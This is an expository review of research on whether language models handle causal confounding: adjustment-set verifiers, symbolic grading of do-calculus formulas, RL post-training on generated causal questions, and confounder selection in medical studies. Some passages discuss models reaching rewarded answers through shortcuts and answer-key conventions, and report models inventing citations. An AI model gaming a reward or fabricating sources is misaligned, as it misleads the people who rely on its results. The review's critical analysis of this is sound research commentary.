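In the paper's main comparison, CALVER got 42.1% and voting got 30.9% on 1,111 groups of eight responses that every rival method had also scored. The first three rows of the table also total 1,111, so the comparison apparently excludes the larger models. On the same responses, a reward model trained to predict which responses people prefer got 30.5%, and a language model acting as judge got 27.4%. CALVER's gain comes from the graph test, since a version that checked the format but not the validity of the adjustment set got 23.5%, slightly less than always taking the first response.

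A bigger judge didn't help much. On a separate, harder pool of 498 CLEAR questions, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose a valid answer 8.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for voting. The judge often wrote sensible criticisms, such as naming a backdoor path that a response had missed, but its scores were no better than voting for finding valid answers. Even a perfect judge could have reached only 23.1%, because the other questions had no valid response to choose. The judge dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence of how well a current model would judge.

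*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting the wrong answers a method corrects separately from the right answers it spoils. In the 576 cases where at least one of the eight responses was valid, CALVER corrected 197 votes and spoiled 54. When an invalid answer had won the vote outright, CALVER found a valid one 68.6% of the time. In the remaining cases, it did slightly worse than voting (78.6% against 82.0%).

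CALVER sometimes passes over a valid answer, even though the grader for CLEAR applies the same graph test. This is probably due to formatting. A response can contain a valid set and still lose points because other parts are missing or garbled. In one published example, a valid answer scored 1 out of 6 and an invalid one scored 4.

Because the checker and the grader use the same test, a high CALVER score on CLEAR is weak evidence of anything beyond the checker's ability to find a valid response when there is one. Only 51.8% of the 1,111 sets of eight responses contained any valid answer, which is more informative about the models. When the graph is supplied, ordinary software can find a valid adjustment set directly, without sampling a language model.

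Only 24 of the 126 problems ask for a backdoor adjustment set. The others are about d-separation, blocked paths and loops. The published breakdown covers one model, the 7B version trained on the format:

| Backdoor problems | Runs | Voting right | CALVER right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary graphs | 36 | 9 (25.0%) | 14 (38.9%) |
| Graphs with hidden common causes | 36 | 3 (8.3%) | 13 (36.1%) |

Each row contains 12 problems, run three times, so the sizes of these gains are very uncertain. Larger sets of backdoor questions give firmer support. CALVER scored 80.2% against voting's 53.9% on the 167 GeneralCI questions, and 56.8% against 39.8% on 410 questions about ten published networks from fields such as medicine and insurance.

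CLEAR's answer list was missing 11 valid selections, which confirms that different right answers occur. Vaidya and colleagues also predicted that CALVER would gain nothing over voting on questions with a single right answer. On CLadder's yes-or-no questions, its score was indeed within two points of voting's.

### DoVerifier and equivalent formulas

Formulas raise a similar difficulty, because a model's formula can be correct but look different from the one in the answer key. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a program called DoVerifier.

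In the example of the 1,000 patients, the answer key might give P(recovery | treatment, severity) while the model writes P(recovery | do(treatment), severity). A grader that compares the text will mark the model wrong, but the two are equal in that graph because severity blocks the only backdoor path. Among severe cases, the recovery rate with treatment is 50% whether treatment is observed or set by intervention. Most of the equivalences DoVerifier found were of this kind.

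DoVerifier starts from the model's formula and tries to turn it into the one in the key. Each step applies either a standard law of probability or a rule of Pearl's do-calculus, which has three rules for adding, removing or exchanging observations and interventions. Every do-calculus rule has a d-separation condition, which the program checks in the graph. It tries shorter sequences of steps before longer ones, up to a limit of 20 steps. He and colleagues used it to grade four small models' formulas for CLadder questions:

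| Model | Text matches the key | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 60% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemma 7B | 80% | 58% | 84% |

DoVerifier can't give a model a lower score than text matching does, because a formula identical to the key needs no steps to reach it. GPT-4o, used as a grader, gave two models lower scores than text matching did, so it must have rejected many formulas that matched the key exactly. This is further evidence that a language model of that generation was an unreliable grader of causal answers.

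Mistral's 94% score is for writing a formula that fits the question, and most CLadder questions are not about backdoor adjustment, so the score doesn't show that Mistral can choose an adjustment set. DoVerifier can also work from a graph that the model wrote, and if the model misread the graph, a derivation that is valid in its version may fail in the true one.

In another experiment, the program gave each model feedback on its formula and asked it to try again. Scores rose by 3 to 20 points, and Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gain, from 73% to 93%. He and colleagues acknowledge that simply being asked a second time may account for some of the improvement.

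Grading with DoVerifier requires a reference answer, but Vaidya and colleagues also used it to choose among responses without one. For each question, they kept the first response whose formula DoVerifier could prove from the graph. This raised accuracy on 240 questions to 80.0%, from 49.6% when they always took the first response. On the 77 questions that involved confounding, accuracy rose from 57.1% to 93.5%. DoVerifier shares no code with CALVER, so the benefit of checking each response doesn't depend on how one program tests validity.

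### Reading the graph from prose

When a question is written in prose, the model has to work out the graph before it can choose an adjustment set. CALVER then tests each set against the graph the model gave in the same response, and the true graph stays hidden until grading. CALVER can therefore detect a set that doesn't follow from the model's graph, but not a graph that misreads the text.

Vaidya and colleagues wrote up the published networks at three levels of directness. One question concerns three proteins, where PKC affects both PKA and Raf, and PKA affects Raf. The only valid set for the effect of PKA on Raf is {PKC}. The most direct version says that one protein "has a direct effect on" another. The next describes the mechanism without listing the arrows, and the least direct is an ordinary narrative, which may include distracting details. The standard 7B Qwen model got these results:

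| Text | Runs | Whole graph right | Voting | CALVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows stated | 132 | 83% | 50.8% | 75.0% |
| Mechanism described | 246 | 37% | 31.3% | 45.5% |
| Ordinary narrative | 273 | 34% | 33.3% | 50.9% |

The rows cover somewhat different sets of problems, so small differences between them mean little. The two less direct versions were easier than real prose, because the researchers kept only passages from which an automatic check could recover the exact graph. With a looser filter, CALVER's lead over voting shrank slightly, to 12.7 and 14.7 points.

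A second set of questions used 80 small graphs, each with a confounder and, as a trap, a variable affected by the treatment. Voting scored 37%, 29% and 30% at the three levels, and CALVER scored 50 to 52 points higher at each. Since CALVER used only the graphs that the model had written from the text, many of the model's invalid answers must have contradicted its own graphs. Split votes can't explain all of this gain, because CALVER still led by 41 points on graphs with a single confounder, where there is one obvious set to choose.

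If the model can write down the graph, a program could use it to find the adjustment set. Vaidya and colleagues tried this by merging the graphs from a model's eight responses and solving the merged graph. They compared the two methods on 153 runs per level in which at least one response contained a readable graph.

| Text | Merged graph, solved by program | CALVER | Runs with any valid response |
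|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows stated | 92.8% | 83.7% | 92.2% |
| Mechanism described | 96.7% | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| Ordinary narrative | 83.7% | 85.6% | 88.2% |

In the middle row, the program found a valid set in 96.7% of runs, although the model had proposed one in only 82.4%. So in at least 14% of runs, the model's graphs contained enough information to answer the question, but none of its eight responses gave a valid set. This small model had difficulty applying the backdoor criterion, separate from any difficulty reading the text.

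Vaidya and colleagues recommend solving a single extracted graph when the model reads the text reliably, and checking each response when its readings differ. The table supports the first recommendation, but it doesn't show that checking is better for difficult texts, because CALVER's two-point lead on ordinary narratives could easily be chance. It is also hard to tell whether the model is reading a text reliably. Its eight graphs mostly agreed even on the narratives, because it tended to make the same mistake each time.

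### One missing arrow

A model can misread much of a graph and still choose a valid set, because validity depends only on the arrows that bear on the backdoor paths or the treatment's effects. On the 80 small graphs, CALVER chose a valid set for about 82% of the narratives, although the model recovered the whole graph from only 6%.

A nearly correct graph can also lead to the wrong adjustment set. Suppose a graph has 100 arrows. Three of them are W → X, W → Y and X → Y, and the other 97 are irrelevant to the effect of X on Y. A model recovers every arrow except W → Y and adds no false ones. Its F1, which researchers often use to combine the share of the model's arrows that are correct with the share of the true arrows that it found, is 99.5%. But the missing arrow is part of the backdoor path X ← W → Y, and without it no adjustment appears necessary.

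For the 1,000 patients, the equivalent mistake would be a graph that omits the effect of severity on recovery. An analyst who relied on that graph could use the raw comparison and conclude that the treatment does harm. CALVER would give this answer full marks because it is valid in the incomplete graph. It would also accept an answer that adjusted for severity, so the choice between the two answers could depend on which came first.

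*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on short generated stories about causes and effects. All twelve recovered the graphs almost perfectly, but they differed much more in judging whether the available information was enough to determine an effect. On the harder of two exams, scores on the right-or-wrong questions, many of which depend on that judgement, ranged from 47.4% to 90.4%. The most common reasoning error was saying that the graph determined an effect when it did not, usually because the story contained an instrumental variable.

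Long documents are harder. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could reconstruct the causal diagrams from 292 academic papers with an average length of about 40,000 characters. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an average F1 of 0.535, but it captured only about 31% of the arrows, weighted by importance. Models almost never reversed an arrow they found. Their main error was leaving arrows out, which can hide a confounder.

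Some of those omissions may be differences of judgement, since each diagram reflects what its authors chose to include. Saklad and colleagues found at least some support in the text for 85–90% of the arrows the models proposed. About 90% of the diagrams contain feedback loops, so an analyst couldn't apply the ordinary backdoor criterion to them even if no arrows were missing.

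## CauGym: training a model to adjust for confounding

In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) tested whether practice helps language models that make mistakes with confounding. They used CauGym, a collection of computer-generated causal questions. After training on 3,500 of them, a model with 14 billion parameters scored 93.5% on CaLM's numerical questions, compared with 55.4% for OpenAI's o3. The training clearly worked, but the model may not have learned to apply the backdoor criterion. Most of the CaLM questions probably need no adjustment, and in the published examples that do, the numbers in the question show what to adjust for.

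### One question, step by step

CauGym's generator copies CaLM's. It creates a random causal graph in which each variable has two possible values. Graphs for the training questions have ten variables. The variables have realistic names with plausible arrows between them, realistic names with random arrows, or meaningless four-letter names. The generator then randomly sets how strongly each variable depends on its causes, simulates data, and puts the probabilities needed for the answer into a text template. The model has to give a number to four decimal places and, for most question types, a yes or no.

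The CaLM team, Chen and colleagues, print an example that needs adjustment. It asks whether students would be more likely to do excellently in a course if they got too little sleep before the exam. Hours studied affects both sleep and the exam score, and sleep and the exam score both affect performance in the course. The question supplies these chances of an excellent performance:

| | Few hours studied (67.82% of students) | Many hours studied (32.18%) |
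|---|---|---|
| Not enough sleep | 55.44% | 63.74% |
| Enough sleep | 93.56% | 95.68% |

The model solution has seven steps, and CauGym uses the same format:

1. Check that the treatment affects the outcome. There is an arrow from sleep to performance.
2. Check that the available probabilities determine the effect. They do.
3. Find a valid adjustment set. The only backdoor path is sleep ← hours studied → exam score → performance, and adjusting for hours studied blocks it.
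4. Write the formula. For each level of hours studied, subtract the chance with enough sleep from the chance without it, then average over the levels.
5. Take the probabilities from the question.
6. Calculate: (0.5544 − 0.9356) × 0.6782 + (0.6374 − 0.9568) × 0.3218 = −0.3613.
7. Use the sign to answer. The number is negative, so the answer is no.

Only step 3 uses the backdoor criterion. A model could get that step right and still lose the point by making an arithmetic mistake.

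### Five training methods

Chen and colleagues started with an open Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason. They briefly trained it on worked solutions, a step they call a cold start, and then compared five ways of continuing the training.

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make a worked solution more likely given the question. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, wrote these solutions by turning the seven steps into ordinary prose.

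GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning that needs only the final answers. The model tries each question several times, and a program checks each attempt's answer and format. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The model can reach the answer by any method that works, including a shortcut.

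PPO, an older method, uses the same rewards but has a second network estimate how well the model is likely to do. The last two methods, DPO and KTO, use a fixed set of good and bad solutions, so the model doesn't learn from its own new attempts.

The table compares supervised fine-tuning and GRPO with the cold-start model and two large reasoning models from 2025.

| Quantity | What it measures | DeepSeek-R1 | o3 | Cold start | Supervised | GRPO |
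|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | Effect on everyone | 74.0% | 84.0% | 63.4% | 85.2% | 99.0% |
| Effect on the treated | Effect on those who got the treatment | 22.0% | 30.0% | 15.6% | 47.0% | 90.0% |
| Controlled direct effect | Effect with mediators fixed at stated values | 54.0% | 59.0% | 55.0% | 82.8% | 99.4% |
| Natural direct effect | Effect with mediators left as they would be without treatment | 46.0% | 43.0% | 29.4% | 56.0% | 94.0% |
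| Natural indirect effect | Effect through mediators alone | 45.0% | 72.0% | 43.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |
| Probability of necessity | Chance that the outcome needed the treatment | 78.0% | 45.0% | 78.8% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| Probability of sufficiency | Chance that treatment would have produced the outcome | 80.0% | 55.0% | 71.4% | 76.6% | 86.6% |
| Average | | 57.0% | 55.4% | 51.0% | 70.2% | 93.5% |

PPO scored 92.1%, close to GRPO, while KTO scored 57.4% and DPO 52.4%. The amount of training per question differed between methods, because GRPO uses many attempts at each question and supervised training uses one solution.

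o3 was only 15 points behind the GRPO model on the average treatment effect, which most other tests in this field cover. o3's overall average is much lower mainly because of its scores on the more specialised quantities.

### Why untrained models score so low

Some of the low scores have little to do with causal reasoning. Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion parameters, scored 0.4% on the average treatment effect and zero on four of the other quantities. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 59.4% on the average treatment effect even before the cold start. The larger model can surely do the arithmetic, so it probably gave answers that the grader couldn't read or ran out of space before answering. Chen and colleagues don't explain the result.

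The effect on the treated has a different problem, which is that the sign in the answer key doesn't match the wording of the question. In the paper's example, the chance of high "appearance" is 43.58% when traffic congestion is low and 5.11% when it is high. The question is whether, in cases with low congestion, high appearance would have been more likely if congestion had been high. The natural answer is no, because the chance would have fallen by 38.47 percentage points. The answer key has "Yes" and +0.3847 because it subtracts the imagined case from the actual one. For the average treatment effect, the key instead subtracts the value without the change from the value with it.

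A model that reasons correctly can easily get the sign wrong here, and training on hundreds of these questions would teach it the convention. Learning the convention may account for much of the rise from 15.6% to 90.0%. When DeepSeek-R1 reworded this example for another test set, it changed the question to whether the chance would be *reduced*, which makes "Yes" the correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 8.2 points higher on the reworded questions than on the originals, perhaps partly because of changes like this one.

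Exact matching also rejects answers that are off only because of rounding. In the sleep example, a model that rounds the two averages to 58.1% and 94.2% before subtracting gets −0.3610, which doesn't match −0.3613. But when Chen and colleagues sorted the mistakes of three versions of their model, arithmetic errors made up at most 2% of the answers to any type of question.

In the same analysis, the cold-start model got 30% of the CaLM questions about the average treatment effect wrong. It did something "unexpected", such as repeating itself, on 28% of the questions and chose the wrong adjustment set on only 1%. After GRPO, it still chose the wrong set on 1%. Training therefore mainly taught the model to finish its answers properly on these questions, although some of the garbled responses might have contained a wrong set if the model had completed them.

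For other quantities, Chen and colleagues did find that the share of wrong adjustment sets fell, from 62% to 4% for the effect on the treated and from 54% to 8% for the natural direct effect. They take this as evidence that the model understands causal graphs better. It's the paper's best evidence for that view, but they don't explain how they distinguished wrong adjustment sets from other mistakes, such as a reversed sign.

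### Questions that need adjustment

Chen and colleagues also altered CaLM's questions to make five harder test sets of 700 questions each. One of them, CauGym-deconfounding, contains only questions that require the backdoor criterion. OpenCausaLab's *CauGym*, the trained model's Hugging Face page, lists the GRPO model's scores by task. Its figures for the rephrased and omitted sets are averaged here.

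| Test set | Change to the questions | Cold start | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CaLM | None | 51.0% | 70.2% | 93.5% |
| Rephrased | New wording throughout | 47.0% | 62.2% | 88.0% |
| Omitted | New wording, and no line naming the quantity | 33.9% | 39.5% | 90.2% |
| Deconfounding | Only questions that need adjustment | 39.2% | 53.9% | 86.5% |
| Redundant | Two irrelevant probabilities added | 50.1% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
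| Insufficient | Two necessary probabilities removed | 51.9% | 54.4% | 86.5% |

The GRPO model still performed well on all of them. Supervised training helped much less when the question didn't name the quantity, which suggests that the model had learned to rely on that line. DeepSeek-R1 scored 40.7% on the deconfounding set, and Chen and colleagues conclude that it is poor at applying the backdoor criterion. But it scored 57.0% on the original questions, so it also lost many points for other reasons.

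The GRPO model scored 97.6% on the deconfounding questions about the average treatment effect, almost as high as on the original ones. Its score on the natural direct effect fell from 94.0% to 57.2%, probably because many of the original questions about this quantity are very easy. CaLM's published example has no mediator between treatment and outcome, so the answer is one supplied probability minus another. With a mediator and a confounder, the model has to average over both.

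The other original questions also seem easy. Their rephrased versions contain 3.1 probabilities on average. Computing an average treatment effect requires two probabilities if there is nothing to adjust for, and six if there is one binary confounder, as in the sleep example. Most of the original questions therefore probably need no adjustment, so the 93.5% is weak evidence about the model's ability to adjust for confounding.

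### The numbers reveal the adjustment set

Even when a question needs adjustment, the model may not have to work out what to adjust for. In the sleep example, adjusting for the exam score would also be valid, because it blocks the same backdoor path and sleep doesn't affect it. But the question gives the six numbers in the formula, which are the performance rates for each combination of sleep and hours studied and the share of students at each level of hours studied. It gives no probabilities split by exam score. There is one obvious way to combine the six numbers, so a model could reach −0.3613 without reading the list of arrows.

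The published deconfounding example works the same way. It has eight variables and 14 arrows, and the task is to find the direct effect of market demand on stress with two mediators held fixed. The only numbers given are four stress rates split by talent, which is a confounder, and the shares of cases with high and low talent. Averaging over talent gives a direct effect of −0.1250.

These questions don't give enough information to make the usual mistake with confounding. A similar question about the 1,000 patients would give the four recovery rates and say that half the patients are severe cases. It wouldn't give the share of severe cases among treated patients, so nobody could calculate the misleading 58% and 72%.

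Two examples aren't enough to show that all 700 questions are like this, but Chen and colleagues say the generator estimates the "required probabilities", and the deconfounding questions contain only 6.4 probabilities on average, so few are likely to be irrelevant. GRPO rewards only the answer and its format, so if the numbers are enough to find the answer, the model can get the full reward without learning to trace paths.

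The redundant set doesn't solve this problem, at least in its published example, where the two extra probabilities concern neither the treatment nor the outcome and so are easy to ignore. A better test would give the outcome rates both overall and split by a third variable, which would be a confounder in half the questions and a collider or mediator in the rest. A model would then need the graph to decide which rates to use.

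The insufficient set comes closer, because noticing that a number is missing can require knowing which numbers the formula needs. But the prompt tells the model to reply "LACK_CONDITION" if it can't solve the question, and every question in the set is missing necessary numbers, so a model that always gave that reply would apparently score 100%. Some gaps are also obvious, since the questions have only 2.1 probabilities left on average. Mixing in complete questions with the same prompt would show whether the model can tell the two kinds apart.

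### Other tests and larger graphs

Because CauGym and CaLM share a generator, a model could score high on CaLM by learning patterns specific to that generator, as Clarke and colleagues argue happened with CLadder. The variety of names in training did affect scores. A version of the GRPO model trained only on questions with realistic names scored 76.3% on the deconfounding set, ten points lower than the full version, and 52.7% on the omitted set.

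Chen and colleagues also tested the GRPO model on questions from other sources. It scored 71.9% on CLadder, compared with 57.7% for the original model. Some improvement is to be expected, because CLadder inspired parts of CaLM's generator and describes graphs in the same kind of sentence. On CLEAR, which asks about paths and adjustment sets without giving probabilities, the score rose only from 43.3% to 47.2%, still below GPT-4's 60.5%. If the model had learned to trace backdoor paths, one would expect a large gain on CLEAR, though few of its questions are about adjustment sets.

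None of this tests whether the skill extends to larger graphs, because the training graphs have ten variables and the graphs in the five altered test sets have at most eight.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, examined more closely what carries over by training Qwen2.5 models on one rung of Pearl's ladder at a time and testing them on all three. Their graphs all have ten variables, but some questions involve more of the graph than others. In the models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning carried over to the other rungs better than supervised training did, and it also did better on questions that involved more of the graph. Under reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter model mostly stopped calculating and guessed, probably because its calculations had rarely earned a reward.

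The comparison favours reinforcement learning somewhat, because the supervised models had to answer without writing out their steps. On the lower two rungs, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model that wrote out its steps did better than a supervised model of the same size that didn't. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), a study of causal training with computer code, cites similar findings from text and visual tasks, where reinforcement learning generalised better and supervised training led to memorising.

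Lu and colleagues' questions include the full probability table for every variable, so the model can delete the arrows into the treatment and calculate the effect directly, without having to choose an adjustment set. A related skill still improved after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini, used as a judge, found that the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models made fewer derivation errors, which include treating an intervention as an observation. The judge was only fairly reliable. One of the researchers checked 30 of its error verdicts and agreed with 25.

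*Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) trained language models to trace paths by asking, for many small graphs, whether a given set of variables d-separates two others. The models then improved significantly on CLEAR's d-separation questions without further training. Before the training, Llama 3 8B scored 60.0% on the yes-or-no version, close to GPT-4's 63.3%. The training graphs had lengths of three to six, while CLEAR's have up to nine variables, so the skill carried over to new wording and perhaps to somewhat larger graphs. The test may have been small, since both scores are consistent with only 30 questions. D-separation is also only part of the backdoor criterion, so a model trained this way would still have to learn not to adjust for variables that the treatment affects.

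## The Coronary Drug Project: choosing confounders without a graph

The tests so far give the model a causal graph or a written description of one. An analyst with real data usually has neither, and must use knowledge of the subject to decide which variables affect both treatment and outcome. To test whether language models can do this, researchers need a real study with a known true effect. A heart disease trial from the 1960s comes close, because one of its treatments was a placebo.

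The Coronary Drug Project enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack and randomly assigned them to one of five drug treatments or a placebo. A 1980 analysis found that men who took their placebo faithfully had a lower death rate than men who didn't. *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?* (Huntington-Klein and Murray, 2024) puts the difference at 13.1 percentage points, or 9.4 after the adjustments made at the time. An inert pill can't plausibly prevent that many deaths, so the difference must come almost entirely from confounding. For example, a man too ill to keep taking his pills is also more likely to die.

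Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, removed most of the difference by adjusting for 39 variables recorded when the 2,787 men in the placebo group joined, and for most of the same variables at visits every four months. The later records matter because a man whose heart failure worsens in the third year may stop taking his pills and then die, and his first examination would not show that change. Murray and Hernán used the version of the adjustment formula that divides by the chance of treatment, and applied it visit by visit. In their main analysis, the difference in five-year mortality fell from 9.6 points to 1.5 with the starting variables alone, and to 0.01 when they added the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the last estimate was −12.2 to 13.2, so getting a result that close to zero was partly luck. Their other models gave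 between −0.7 and 4.5 points.

### Asking models about one variable at a time

Huntington-Klein and Murray asked GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet which variables in this trial were confounders. They compared the answers with expert lists from three studies: the 1980 analysis, a 2016 re-analysis, and *Synthesizing Subject-matter Expertise for Variable Selection in Causal Effect Estimation* (Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues, 2024). The 2024 study added variables such as depression and education, and dropped others for lack of evidence. As non-confounders, Huntington-Klein and Murray used 60 other variables from the trial's records that none of the three studies had chosen.

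The direct prompt was a question about whether a variable was a confounder. The indirect method used separate questions about how the variable was related to taking the medication and to mortality. GPT-4o and Claude answered every prompt ten times.

With the indirect method, Claude labelled as confounders 80–86% of the variables that experts had selected and 65–74% of those they had rejected. (These are probably the shares labelled that way in all ten runs, since the average over all of Claude's answers was higher, at 89.5%.) The label is only weak evidence. At the middle of both ranges, if half the candidates were real confounders, a "yes" from Claude would raise the probability that a given variable was one from 50% to only about 54%.

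With the direct prompt, the models did well on the 1980 list but poorly on later changes to it. Only GPT-4o accepted at least half of the variables added in 2016. The models were more likely to accept the variables that the 2024 study had dropped than the ones added in 2016.

The answers were also unstable. Changing the order of the multiple-choice options moved 36.7% of variables for Claude and 65.7% for GPT-4o from one category to another (never, sometimes or always a confounder). Those figures exaggerate the effect of order, because answers also vary by chance. If a model labels a variable a confounder 90% of the time, two batches of ten answers with the options in the same order will fall into different categories about 45% of the time. But 4.6% of variables for Claude and 16.3% for GPT-4o moved between never and always, which chance can't easily explain.

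### Whether the expert lists are a fair standard

Some of the 60 "non-confounders" look like confounders. Cigarettes per day is one of them, although cigarette smoking is on all three expert lists. Huntington-Klein and Murray included it because the trial recorded it for only some of the men, a reason unrelated to its causal effects. They included shortness of breath at night and swollen ankles as expected side effects of the trial's active drugs, but both are also common signs of heart failure. Other entries, such as far-sightedness, are much less likely to be confounders.

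The prompts also left out facts that the experts had. They mentioned only "a certain medication X", without saying that it was a placebo or that the patients had survived heart attacks. Without those facts, it would be reasonable to assume that side effects make people stop taking the drug.

The missing information may also explain some of the disagreement over the 2016 additions. All ten are follow-up records of medicines or illnesses for which the 1980 list included only records from the start of the trial. If X were a real drug, it could affect whether a patient later needed diuretics. The backdoor criterion rules out adjusting for effects of the treatment, so rejecting follow-up diuretics could be sensible. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models readily accepted blood tests that were also labelled as follow-up measurements.

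The indirect method counted a variable as a confounder if the model's answers related it to both adherence and mortality, even if those answers described neither relation as causal. It would therefore wrongly count the collider in an M-graph as a confounder. The answer options also left out the possibility that taking the medication affected the variable.

Whether adjustment removes confounding depends on the whole set of variables, and different sets can work equally well. Debertin and colleagues found that every adjustment set they tried gave similar, biased estimates when they used only variables measured at the start. When they added later measurements, the best set came from a graph built around causes of death. They recommend starting with everything that predicts the outcome, because adjusting for a predictor that doesn't affect treatment can make the estimate more precise without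 adding bias, so a language model that includes too many such variables does less harm than its score suggests.

A fairer test would be to run the analysis with each model's list and measure how close the placebo's estimated effect is to zero. The trial's wide confidence intervals would make it hard to tell good lists from mediocre ones, but the test would at least penalise mistakes that push the estimate away from zero.

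Huntington-Klein and Murray accept that the experts may be wrong where the models disagree with them, but argue that the models are so inconsistent that they are unlikely to disagree because they know better. This is a good argument, particularly for the variables whose status reversed when the order of the options changed. The experiment is stronger evidence that these models were unreliable than of how often they were wrong.

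### Newer models and other diseases

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on the models of 2025 or 2026, although Huntington-Klein and Murray released their code so that others could. The closest newer test is *General-Purpose Versus Domain-Specific AI for Systematic Confounder Identification in Multiple Sclerosis* (May 2026), in which Wiehe, Woeste and Cuk asked two models for the confounders in a comparison of two multiple sclerosis drugs. They checked the answers against a list of 28 confounders from IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments.

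Claude Opus 4.5 found 89% of the 28 confounders, but only 43% of its suggestions were right. If those percentages have their usual meanings, it named about 58 variables to find 25 of the 28. Gemini 3 found 43% of the 28. The two models also invented 22% of their citations. A specialised system, Regulaido, found 89% with no wrong suggestions, but it searches regulatory databases and may have had access to the IQWiG paper. The researchers work for a company, Pharos Labs, and the comparison covers only one disease. Claude's result does match the pattern in the older study, since its list included most of the experts' confounders and many variables they had rejected. One of the variables counted as an error was time since the last relapse, which many doctors would probably consider relevant to both prescribing and prognosis.

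Drawing a graph requires more than listing variables. Aziz and Brookhart (2025), in *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed*, had GPT-4o and o1 draw 15 graphs for a study of whether statins prevent heart disease. The researchers checked the graphs for the seven factors in a standard risk score. Seven graphs had six of the factors, and none included race.

Six graphs left out cholesterol, including all three from o1. This omission is serious because high cholesterol is a main reason for prescribing statins and also a cause of heart disease. Cholesterol is difficult to draw correctly because it is a confounder before treatment and a mediator afterwards, so it must appear in the graph twice. One of GPT-4o's graphs had a two-way arrow between statins and cholesterol, which creates a loop, so the backdoor criterion can't be applied.

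The risk score is also an imperfect standard, because it lists what predicts heart disease rather than what makes doctors prescribe statins. Both models date from 2024, so the study provides little evidence about current ones.

*CausalNHANES* (Gao, Lin and Hu, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on questions based on a US health survey. Twenty of the 80 scenarios contained no causal relationship, and every model claimed there was one in at least one of these. A model that did this could still be fairly accurate, since one that got 90% of such scenarios right would have an 88% chance of failing at least one of the twenty. Confounder identification was a separate pass-or-fail task that didn't count towards the main score.

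*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) contains 174 questions from political science papers and causal inference textbooks. The model gets a dataset and a description of its columns, and must choose a method and name the variables to adjust for. The chosen variables must include a minimal valid set and exclude listed mistakes such as mediators and colliders. This is fairer than requiring an exact match to a list, because it allows harmless extra variables. It can still reject a correct answer when there are two different minimal sets, as in the diabetes graph.

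The tested model chose the right general method for 81% of the questions but got every part of the design right for only 38%. Those parts include details unrelated to confounding, such as the cutoff in a design that compares people just above and below a threshold. Only 40 of the questions rely on adjustment alone, so the 38% doesn't measure how well the model chooses confounders.

For now, a language model's list of confounders is more useful as a draft to be reviewed than as a final decision. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) describes a system that works this way. GPT-5-mini draws a separate graph for each hospital patient, averaging 14 variables and 21 arrows, and must support its reasoning with quotes from the patient's chart. A viewer shows the graph and the reasoning next to the patient's record so that people can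 check them.

### Naming what nobody measured

A model can also suggest confounders that are missing from the data. Researchers can measure these if the study hasn't begun, or account for them afterwards in a sensitivity analysis. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, Zhang and Feng, 2026) tested both the suggestion of confounders and the sensitivity analysis on four published medical studies.

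The sensitivity analysis used the E-value, which is the strength a hidden common cause would need in order to explain away a result completely. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In one of the studies, the ratio for smoking and pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, was 2.132. The E-value is 2.132 + √(2.132 × 1.132) = 3.69. A hidden factor associated with both smoking and fibrosis by risk ratios of 3.69 could account for the whole result, but a factor with weaker associations with both could not. ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated all 11 E-values correctly without being given the formula. DeepSeek V3 was off by up to 0.23.

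Each model also listed three possible unmeasured confounders for each study. Xiang and colleagues judged the suggestions plausible but did not score them, and some were clearly better than others. In a study of Alzheimer's drugs and survival, disease severity is the obvious candidate, as it was for the 1,000 patients. Three models listed it, while ChatGPT-5 mini listed diet, sleep and stress. Gemini also listed how well patients kept to their treatment, which comes after the decision to treat. For a study of weight loss and back pain, two models listed pain medication, which is at least as likely to be an effect of back pain as a cause.

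Another approach is to look for signs of hidden confounding in the data. *LLM-based Agents for Automated Confounder Discovery and Subgroup Analysis in Causal Inference* (2025) uses open medical models to re-examine patients whose estimated effects have wide confidence intervals, and treats persistent uncertainty as a hint of an unobserved confounder. This hint is weak because a small group of patients can produce a wide interval without any confounding.

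### Imputing the missing confounder

When a hidden common cause acts directly on treatment and outcome, no set of measured variables is valid. *Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that a language model should fill in the missing variable. The method, ProCI, works as follows:

1. The model reads descriptions of the treatment, the outcome and the measured variables, and names a plausible missing confounder. For a job training programme, it suggested access to childcare.
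2. It chooses a type of distribution for that variable, such as yes-or-no or bell-shaped.
3. For each person, it estimates the distribution's parameters from that person's measured variables, treatment and outcome. A program then draws a value at random.
4. The model guesses what each person's outcome would have been under the other treatment.
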